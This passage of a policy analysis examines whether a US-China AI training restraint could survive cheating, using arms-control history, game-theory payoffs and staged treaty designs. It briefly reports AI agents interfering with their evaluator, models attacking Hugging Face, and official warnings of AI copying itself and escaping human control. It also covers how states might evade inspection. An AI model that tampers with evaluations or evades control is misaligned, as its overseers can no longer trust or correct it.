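Some of the delay came from uncertainty, which was sometimes reasonable because American officials had made mistakes before. In the 1980s the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had ground-based lasers able to attack satellites. Hoffman writes that American scientists who visited the test site in 1989 found equipment comparable to ordinary industrial lasers. Roberts adds that the Reagan administration's failure to prove its claims about Soviet chemical and biological attacks in Asia made allies less willing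 to trust later American evidence.

How much a complying state lost depended heavily on its other weapons. Neither the Krasnoyarsk radar nor the 9M729 missile stopped the United States from being able to retaliate with nuclear missiles from submarines, so it could safely spend years arguing over the violations. Britain and France had no comparable protection in the 1930s. Spare industrial capacity also helped, but slowly. American shipyards could build enough ships to win a long naval war, but not soon enough to prevent the early defeats.

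Only one of these violations ended with the cheater backing down, perhaps because only that cheater wanted to keep the agreement. Germany hated the Treaty of Versailles, and by 1934 Japan wanted to be free of the naval limits. Krepon guesses that Russia's generals wanted to regain weapons that Gorbachev had bargained away in 1987. None of the three had much to fear from a response that only ended the treaty. But the Soviet Union wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, which limited American missile defences, and Gorbachev also wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons. The United States could threaten to deny him both.

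### How far these cases apply to AI

The sample leaves out violations that stayed secret, so it probably makes cheating look easier to detect than it is. It also makes cheating look more common, because agreements that every party kept attract less attention. Roberts notes that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures between Iklé's article and 2001.

The losses in these cases are also biased downward, because governments tend to sign agreements that they think they could survive if the other side cheated. The United States, for example, accepted a biological weapons ban that had no inspections after deciding that it did not want the weapons. Modest losses under such agreements are therefore weak evidence that a state would lose little under a training restraint, which would require it to give up something it wants very much.

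A cheater could adapt some of the old methods to AI. Germany moved forbidden work to another country, and a government today could rent or build data centres abroad. Russia combined two kinds of permitted tests to develop a forbidden missile. A laboratory could divide a large training run into pieces that each looked legal, or describe work on more capable models as safety research. An inspector who checked each activity separately might find nothing wrong.

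The timing is less encouraging, because a state might have a year or less to respond to secret AI training, which is shorter than any of the delays in the table. A radar or a new class of battleship takes years to build, so the complying side in these cases could hesitate for a long time and still recover. With AI, a government that took six years to agree on what its intelligence meant, as the United States did with the 9M729, would almost certainly be too late.

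A country that paused AI training could switch its chips back to training much faster than a navy could build ships. That advantage depends on the government keeping its researchers together and being willing to act on imperfect evidence of cheating.

It would also be harder to verify that an AI violation had been undone. Americans could watch the Soviet Union tear down a radar 30 storeys high. If China or the United States admitted to training a forbidden model and promised to delete it, the other side could never be sure that no copy remained on a drive somewhere.

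## Whether each side reads the other's incentives correctly

A country may break a pledge only because it wrongly expects its rival to do so. Suppose the United States and China both prefer mutual restraint, but each thinks the other would rather get ahead. Each may then cheat to protect itself, and both would receive P, the payoff when both cheat.

### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and the standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to a low S, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before reacting, but a more vulnerable state has to act on the first ambiguous sign. High exposure therefore makes false alarms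 more likely and real cheating more harmful.

According to Jervis, leaders don't notice that their own weapons frighten the other side, and they assume it knows their intentions are peaceful. They then treat its objections as proof of hostility. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

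Some planners never consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and it recommended building. It left out the case where neither did. An official who asks only how to win the AI race also leaves out mutual restraint.

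### How confident a state has to be

In an assurance game, a state should comply if it is confident enough that its rival will. Let q be the chance that the rival complies. The state can expect qR + (1−q)S if it complies and qT + (1−q)P if it cheats. Complying is better when q(R−T) is greater than (1−q)(P−S), which means that q must be above

(P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S)).

With the middle set of numbers from the RAND model (R = 6, T = 4.6, P = 3 and S = 1.4), this gives the 53 percent mentioned earlier.

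Now suppose both countries have these payoffs, but each thinks the other cares less about the shared dangers of racing. In the RAND model, each believes the other's cost c is 1 when it is really 3.

| | Each state's real payoffs | What its rival believes they are |
|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 6 |
| T | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| P | 3 | 5 |
| S | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Type of game | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma |

A state with the payoffs in the right-hand column would cheat whatever the other side did. Each country therefore expects the other to cheat, so it races, and both get 3 instead of 6. Each sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its expectation.

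Milder suspicion can have the same result. Suppose each country thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival has the payoffs on the left, which is above the threshold. A rival with those payoffs has doubts too, and if each country thinks such a rival would comply only 85 percent of the time, the overall chance of compliance falls to 51 percent, which is below the threshold, and both race.

A government can make two errors here:

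- If it mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, it races and its rival responds in kind. It forfeits R−P, which is 3 in this example.
- If it mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, it complies while its rival cheats. This costs it P−S, or 1.6 with the same values of P and S.

In this example, a state loses nearly twice as much from undue suspicion as from undue trust, yet it needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will comply before it complies itself. The threshold is this high because it is calculated for a rival that won't notice cheating and react. A state that races secretly against a faithful rival gets 4.6, only 1.4 less than if it had complied. If the rival would quickly notice and race too, the state would get only 3 by racing, and the threshold would fall to 35 percent, which is (P−S)/(R−S). Good monitoring can therefore make a pledge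 easier to keep even before anyone cheats.

How the two errors compare depends on the stakes. In the last set of RAND numbers, where coming first is worth 20, a state forgoes 4 if it is wrongly suspicious and loses 3.6 if it is wrongly trusting. If a cheated state might also be dominated, misplaced trust would be much more harmful than suspicion.

### The perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous thought the nuclear arms race might rest on each side misreading the other's incentives. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public declarations from both countries. Earlier researchers had usually treated the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower most wants to be the only one with nuclear weapons. Plous concluded that it was better described as a "perceptual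 dilemma", in which both sides most preferred mutual disarmament but each believed that the other most wanted to arm alone.

The stand-ins' answers can't establish what Soviet leaders privately wanted, and politicians have good reason to say they prefer peace even if they don't. The evidence that the two sides misread each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that both would have disarmed if they had understood each other.

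People on both sides of a security dilemma tend to believe that they are only reacting. Some strategists reject this kind of explanation. A speaker in proceedings published by NIPP (2021), an American think tank, argued that American weapons programmes since the 1960s were reactions to what opponents built and did, and did not drive the Soviet build-up. That may be true of particular weapons, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists much the same about the Americans.

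Assuming that a rival is merely frightened can also be disastrous. Jervis points out that British leaders, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, tended to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy suited a Germany that would accept the existing order, but Hitler's Germany would not. A government therefore needs evidence about the particular rival it faces.

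### What China seems to want

China's official plans give little sign of a state-led race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on getting industries to use AI. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that the government has not tried to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

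Spending supports the same conclusion. The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending may reflect what a country can afford rather than what it wants. *War and Misperception*, another article by Jervis, separates mistakes about a state's motives from mistakes about the situation it faces. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they might spend far more if they could.

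Leaders of Chinese AI companies have become more ambitious in public. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes an NBC News report that Alibaba had embraced both AGI and superintelligence by October 2025. A year later, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The blogger gets the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they recognize the potential gains from advanced AI more than the dangers.

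The Chinese government has written about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans may realise. In September 2024, an official safety framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A new version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Yet he has also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, as quoted in Wang (王, 2026), *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径*.

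The strongest warning appeared on November 16, 2026, in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's (青原) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the wording was unlikely to be a mistake.

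The essay doesn't call for slowing down, however, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The warning is one sentence in a long essay on governance. The essay also blames unnamed countries for eroding trust between the great powers by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

McGuire's view that Beijing mainly fears falling further behind also has support. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need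 to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks".

These two fears are compatible. McGuire compared China's fear of falling behind with its fear of terrorists using AI, not with its fear of losing control of AI. Whether China would keep to a training restraint depends on which of the three fears is strongest when it has a chance to cheat. A shared disaster would make cheating less attractive to Beijing only if Chinese leaders thought their own systems might cause it. Some Chinese writing places the danger elsewhere. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), called loss of control a real risk and attributed the attack to America's lack of attention to safety.

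The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI seriously but have not accepted it as a reason to stay behind the United States. This doesn't show that China wants to dominate the United States, because a country that would accept equal limits but not permanent second place would also refuse a freeze at current levels. China's response to an offer of equal limits would be better evidence of its aims than its response to a freeze.

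### How Washington looks from Beijing

Chinese observers have at least as much reason to think that the United States prefers advantage. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, says the last three American administrations shared the premise that China is America's most important strategic competitor in AI. An account of Cai's views published by Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance traces US pressure from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei, through Biden's chip controls, to reports that the second Trump administration considered banning Chinese models.

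Americans who support these controls usually describe them as protection against a dangerous rival. But controls that keep China weaker also make it less secure, which gives it a reason to smuggle chips and build its own. American officials can then treat the smuggling as further evidence that China can't be trusted. This is close to the spiral Jervis describes, although a China that wanted to overtake the United States would smuggle chips too.

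Washington's own words make matters worse. The first line of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where, Transformer reports, a Chinese participant complained that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

Trump's remarks about cooperation have varied. He agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, then in early October rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. A cautious Chinese planner would probably give more weight to nearly a decade of export controls than to a phrase from a press conference.

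Trump's statement that China can buy certain American chips is some evidence that the US government does not value its lead above everything else. But when Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged this in an interview after the May 2026 summit, he immediately added that it would be "dumb" to sell technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States, according to another article from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

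American officials also disagree about what winning means. Transformer says that many in the Biden administration believed the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that the world ran on American technology instead of China's. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) quotes a similar definition. A secret model could help a country reach AGI first but couldn't win it customers, so a government that held Sacks's view would have less reason to train in secret. It might still refuse any limit that made American products less attractive.

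### Who gains from talk of a race

Transformer argues that American companies have promoted the idea of a race with China for their own ends. In 2017, it says, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, partly to argue for looser copyright rules.

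Companies have used competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States needs tighter chip controls to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company recommends a policy that would help its own business, so a government shouldn't accept either one's description of China without checking it.

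But a company can profit from a true claim. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, a goal that did not come from American lobbyists. Chinese companies' models have since come within months of the best American ones. Transformer itself accepts that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns.

Much of the dispute is about which race people mean. China plainly competes with the United States for customers, talent and military advantage. Transformer's evidence is against something narrower, a Chinese national effort to reach AGI first and gain a decisive lead. That evidence predates the Qiushi essay and the most recent company statements. Neither ordinary competition nor the lack of an AGI project today shows whether China would keep a training restraint or secretly break it.

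Talk of a race can also help cause one. If American officials believe that China will race regardless, they have no reason to offer restraint, and China never has to decide whether to accept it. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, warns of a related effect in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). Falcucci cites research showing that people become less willing to cooperate against a common threat when someone describes their adversary in hostile terms. That could happen even if, as Falcucci allows, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's assessment of China is right.

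### Whose incentives, and whose word?

The analysis so far gives each country a single set of payoffs, but governments contain people who want different things. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, points to reports that the American military used AI to choose targets in Iran while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou thinks this reveals deep conflict within the US government over who controls AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that China's policy ideas don't all come from Xi, and that the state doesn't fully control Chinese companies.

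A state deciding whether to comply therefore has to judge whether the rival's leaders want to keep the pledge and whether they can make everyone else keep it. If American officials are 90 percent sure that Xi would want to comply, and 60 percent sure that he could then stop every agency and company from cheating, their overall confidence is 54 percent, barely above the threshold in the earlier example. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) lists such problems of control, along with poor intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation, among the reasons states struggle to end arms races.

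A state can have reason to understate or overstate how much it wants a deal. Jervis explains that a state that wants cooperation should play down what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if its rival cheated, and exaggerate how much it values a deal. But if it seems too eager, its rival can demand concessions in return for cooperating. China might therefore exaggerate its willingness to race in order to get export controls lifted, and the United States might exaggerate its willingness to walk away in order to keep them. A negotiator who took these threats literally would mistake hard bargaining for a prisoner's dilemma.

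In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued guidelines telling developers to improve their ability to detect and block bad behaviour by AI agents. Because the guidelines put some burden on China's own companies, they are better evidence of concern than a speech about human control. But they are weak evidence about secret military work, which a government could exempt from its own rules without telling anyone.

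## Whether staged and conditional terms can cap the loss

A government that is unsure of its rival's intentions can still limit how much it risks at any one time. If it carries out a pledge in small parts, and checks that the rival has done its share before going further, it will lose only what it gave up in one part if the rival cheats, instead of everything it pledged.

### Small steps and good faith

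The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with two people who each promise to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Once one has paid, the other may prefer to keep the money. If they divide the gift into many small payments, each can test the other while risking only a small payment, and neither has much reason to end the arrangement just to avoid making one.

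One state still has to go first. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause AI "because the Chinese won't pause". The psychologist Charles Osgood wrote *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) for this kind of deadlock. Under his plan, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), one state announces a series of small concessions, makes the first without waiting for a deal, and invites the other to respond. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout and makes larger concessions only if the rival reciprocates. Lifland and colleagues similarly suggest that the United States start with domestic AI limits and then try to extend them to other countries.

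The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a concession reassures the other side only if it gives up enough that a state planning to exploit the other side would be unlikely to make it. The concession must also be small enough that the state making it can survive a betrayal. Kydd applies this to Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s, which included the lopsided missile cuts of the INF Treaty.

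Suppose American officials think there is a 60 percent chance that China wants mutual restraint, and they are sure that if it does, it will take a proposed first step. If a China that planned to cheat would take the step half the time, seeing China take it should raise their estimate to 75 percent. If a cheating China would take it only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 94 percent. An estimate that high would justify complying even under the last set of RAND numbers, where the threshold is 90 percent.

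Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television said the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly done this already. Washington has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. American officials had their own reasons for these measures, though, so by Kydd's standard they are weak evidence that the United States would keep a costly pledge.

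### Dividing an exposure of 1.6

In the first set of RAND numbers, a state that complies alone risks losing 1.6. If the two countries divide the pledge into eight equal steps and check each before taking the next, the complying state risks only 0.2 at a time.

Splitting the pledge into steps also changes the rival's incentives. It would gain 0.6 by cheating on the whole pledge but only 0.075 by cheating on one step. Each step that both sides keep is worth 0.125 to the rival, so if it cheats on the first step and the other side then stops, it loses the remaining seven steps, worth 0.875 in total. Staging therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a deal that the rival does better to keep, at least at the start.

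Staging the pledge can fail to cap the loss in three ways. First, the pledge may not divide into steps that put equal amounts at risk. If the first seven steps each put 0.05 at risk, the eighth puts 1.25 at risk. A rival can build a perfect record on the seven low-risk steps and then cheat on the eighth.

Late discovery also increases the loss. A state that finds the cheating three steps late has taken four steps with nothing in return and lost 0.8. Dividing the pledge into 80 steps instead of eight doesn't help if the state takes them ten times as fast, because the loss depends on how much it gives up between a breach and its discovery. If inspectors need six months to verify each step, eight steps take four years.

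Finally, the rival has no reason to comply on the eighth and last step, where cheating gains it 0.075 and there are no later steps to lose. A state that expects this won't take the eighth step, which makes the seventh the last, and the same reasoning can rule out every earlier step. The problem doesn't arise in an assurance game, where the rival prefers to comply even on the last step.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the countries could leave the number of steps open, or each could put up a deposit worth more than 0.075 that it loses if it cheats. They could also make each step half of what remains, so the rest of the deal is always worth more than the gain from cheating. But the first step would then put 0.8 at risk.

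### Four designs for an AI pledge

Four proposals apply these ideas to AI. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that both countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual slowdown. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, with MIRI's full ban taking effect in the fourth. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips that would themselves enforce agreed rules.

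The table gives the main terms. For throttling, it assumes that the United States would do this by restricting advanced chips.

| | What the sides exchange | What they check | What follows a violation | What a complying state risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Promises to slow certain work when a sign appears | The signs, and whether work then slows | Penalties large enough to make cheating unwise | Almost nothing before a sign appears, as much as in a pause afterwards |
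| Throttling | Both slow down, and the United States eases restrictions | Research in both countries and where the chips go | The United States restricts chips again, or China resumes | United States: its own slowdown and the chips already delivered. China: the progress it gave up |
| MIRI's stages | Declarations, then information, then limits on training | Chips, data centres and researchers | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force | Little in the first three stages, most of the stake in the fourth |
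| Rule-enforcing chips | Both use chips that obey the same rules | Chip production, sales and random samples | The chip blocks the work, and other states retaliate for tampering | What the rival does on other chips, and interference with its own |

### Warning signs that trigger a slowdown

Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries can agree on which catastrophes to avoid even if they agree on little else. Her warning signs include rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly calls for early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line.

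Some of these signs may have appeared already. Wagman herself mentions that OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A pledge that referred only to "increasingly sophisticated" attempts could take effect on its first day or lead to long arguments. Negotiators would need numbers, such as the share of a company's research that AI does without human help. But those numbers would come from inside the companies, and a government that wanted to continue could report a figure just below the limit.

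A single trigger also delays the risk without spreading it over stages. Neither country gives up anything until the trigger is met, but then both have to slow down all at once, when AI is more capable and a secret lead is worth more. Several triggers would work better. The first might require each country to cut its research computing by a tenth, and later ones might require larger cuts.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but she wants cheating to be detectable and to leave the cheater worse off than complying would. As in Gan's example, that may deter a rival but gives the complying state little protection if the rival cheats anyway.

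### Throttling as a bargaining tool

Goldstein and Salib start from China's refusal to accept permanent second place. A threat to throttle lowers the payoff China can expect without a deal (P), which makes a mutual slowdown more attractive to it.

The threat of American export controls has some force. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls them the biggest constraint on China's AI development. A War on the Rocks article compares them with China's controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and concludes that the American restrictions would hurt for longer. The two countries used these controls against each other in 2025, then agreed to suspend their measures for a year.

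But the threat may weaken with time. The Carnegie Endowment says China is determined to build its own AI supply chain and has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* says most American firms found ways around earlier tariffs and export controls meant to pull them out of China. The controls are also hard to check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they rest on the assumption that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access over the internet, but they provide none of these abilities.

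Chip sales would be easy to split into stages. If the United States released a year's supply in monthly lots and discovered a breach after four months, China would keep a third of the chips. But chips are a dangerous reward, because more computing power would help China catch up faster if it cheated. Renting out chips in data centres abroad would be safer, since the United States could cut off access. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes another condition, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar large exports of the best chips to any country unless inspectors had found it compliant with safeguards.

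China would give up research in return for access that Washington could withdraw for unrelated reasons. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced tighter chip rules that gave the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, as Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly. Threatening China with tighter controls is a poor way to bargain if China doubts that complying will end the threat.

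Brookings would keep export controls out of the AI talks and limit the talks to exchanging technical practices. That would avoid a dispute over chips, but it would leave the United States with little to offer China in return for a demanding pledge.

### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues present their stages as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The two presidents promise not to use AI for certain purposes, nor to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries begin tracking chips.
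2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including the ban on large training runs.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it.

The early stages would build trust and experience, much as an agreement on safety testing could, but a country gives up very little until the fourth stage, which also puts its AI chips under monitoring. Negotiators could split that stage into smaller steps by moving an eighth of each country's chips into monitored sites at a time. The ban on research would be harder to split, because a discovery made in one exempt laboratory could be useful everywhere.

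The full agreement has a fast procedure for suspected cheating. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the governing council then calls for an inspection, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, so inspectors could arrive within about a week of the complaint. But the council must decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Blocking one would look suspicious, but the other government would still have to decide what to do without proof.

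### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove what the chip had done and, in some versions, prevent a violation, while the other designs mostly respond to one after it happens.

A cheater might alter the devices during production, so inspectors would test a random sample. If they tested one in 1,000 and always recognised tampering, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Testing one in 200 would raise the chance to 99 percent. If only ten devices were altered, testing one in 1,000 would give inspectors a 1 percent chance of finding any.

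The chips would protect a state better against secret training than against model theft. Aarne and Petrie say that a cheater would need many altered chips to develop powerful models illegally, but perhaps only one to copy a finished model out of the system. Older chips without the second processor would also need separate monitoring.

Scher and colleagues mention a possible solution to the problem of the last step: locks that would stop a chip from running unless several countries kept approving it. If each approval lasted a month, a cheater would always have another month's computing to lose. But a country might withhold approval to weaken a rival that had complied. Aarne and Petrie worry that one bloc could exploit flaws in such a licensing system to restrict the other's chips. They suggest using two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This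 might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 percent. The paired processors would guard against hidden flaws, but not against a government that openly refuses to renew a licence.

### Why equal terms can be unequal

The leader's models will probably be the first to show a warning sign. If only the leader must then pause, it loses its lead as the follower catches up, even if neither country cheats. If both countries must pause, the follower stays in second place.

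Inspections that are equally accurate in both countries can also protect one country less than the other. McGuire expects China to produce 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. If inspectors missed 1 percent of each country's new chips at that ratio, the United States could hide computing power equal to half of China's entire production, while China could hide only one five-thousandth of American production. Foreign and smuggled chips would narrow the gap, but China would still have more to fear from the same error rate.

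Negotiators could allow for this by setting the same absolute limit on hidden chips for both countries, which would require much more thorough inspections in the United States. China might also prefer a temporary slowdown by the leader, with a fixed point at which both countries stop, to a freeze. But American critics would see both proposals as concessions, and the leader would want stronger guarantees that the follower would stop on time.

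### Automatic exits and false alarms

An exit clause frees a complying state from its promises once it has evidence of cheating. If the clause is automatic, the rival can't use months of negotiation to extend its lead. But an automatic clause can also end an agreement that both sides are keeping.

Suppose the two countries check each other once a month, and each check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly reporting a violation. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would have only a 30 percent chance of lasting five years, even if nobody cheated. If ending it required two independent checks to report a violation in the same month, that chance would rise to 98 percent. But if each check catches 80 percent of real violations, both would catch the same violation only 64 percent of the time.

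A false alarm does less harm if the response to it is small. After one alarm, both countries could go back one step while they investigate, and end the agreement only if a second check confirms the violation. In the eight-step example, each country loses 0.125 by going back one step and the full value of 1 by ending a completed agreement. This approach works only if the investigation is much shorter than the response window.

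MIRI's withdrawal clause is designed to stop a country from benefiting from the agreement and then openly leaving to race. A country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips before it leaves. But a victim of secret cheating that withdrew under this rule would have to give up its chips just when it needed them. A safer treaty would let the victim suspend its own limits after a confirmed violation without formally withdrawing.

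Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI data centres. These would make retaliation almost immediate, but a false alarm could then destroy an industry. A country could also use the switches as a first strike, or a hacker might find a way to trigger them.

### If AI advances faster than the steps

Critics can argue that small steps suit weapons that take years to build, but that AI may change too suddenly for them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If an early agreement let each country keep 1,000 chips outside inspection, another advance of that size would mean those chips could do the work that took 7,200 before. The complying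 state would then face a much larger risk even though nobody had broken a rule.

Slow steps also leave time for the race to continue. If eight steps took four years and McGuire is right that models double in capability every four months, models outside the limits would double 12 times before the countries finished the last step. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring may become harder the longer an agreement takes, as chips spread and governments build secret facilities.

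Computing limits could tighten automatically to account for ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues say the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so lowering the limit by two-thirds each year would roughly offset this. That wouldn't protect against a sudden jump, which is one reason they also want to ban the research behind these gains.

The early steps could also prepare for a larger one, since officials can locate chips, test inspection equipment and agree on procedures before either country gives up much. If a warning sign then appeared, they could impose limits in weeks instead of starting years of talks. This is the best argument for MIRI's first three stages, though this preparation would speed up the fourth without making it safer.

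A rival's sudden advance would also hurt a state outside an agreement, because the rival could make the same discovery in an open race. The pledge adds to the complying state's exposure only if it has left that state less able to respond. The objection is therefore weak against early steps that leave a country's chips, researchers and laboratories ready for use, and much stronger against later steps that remove them.
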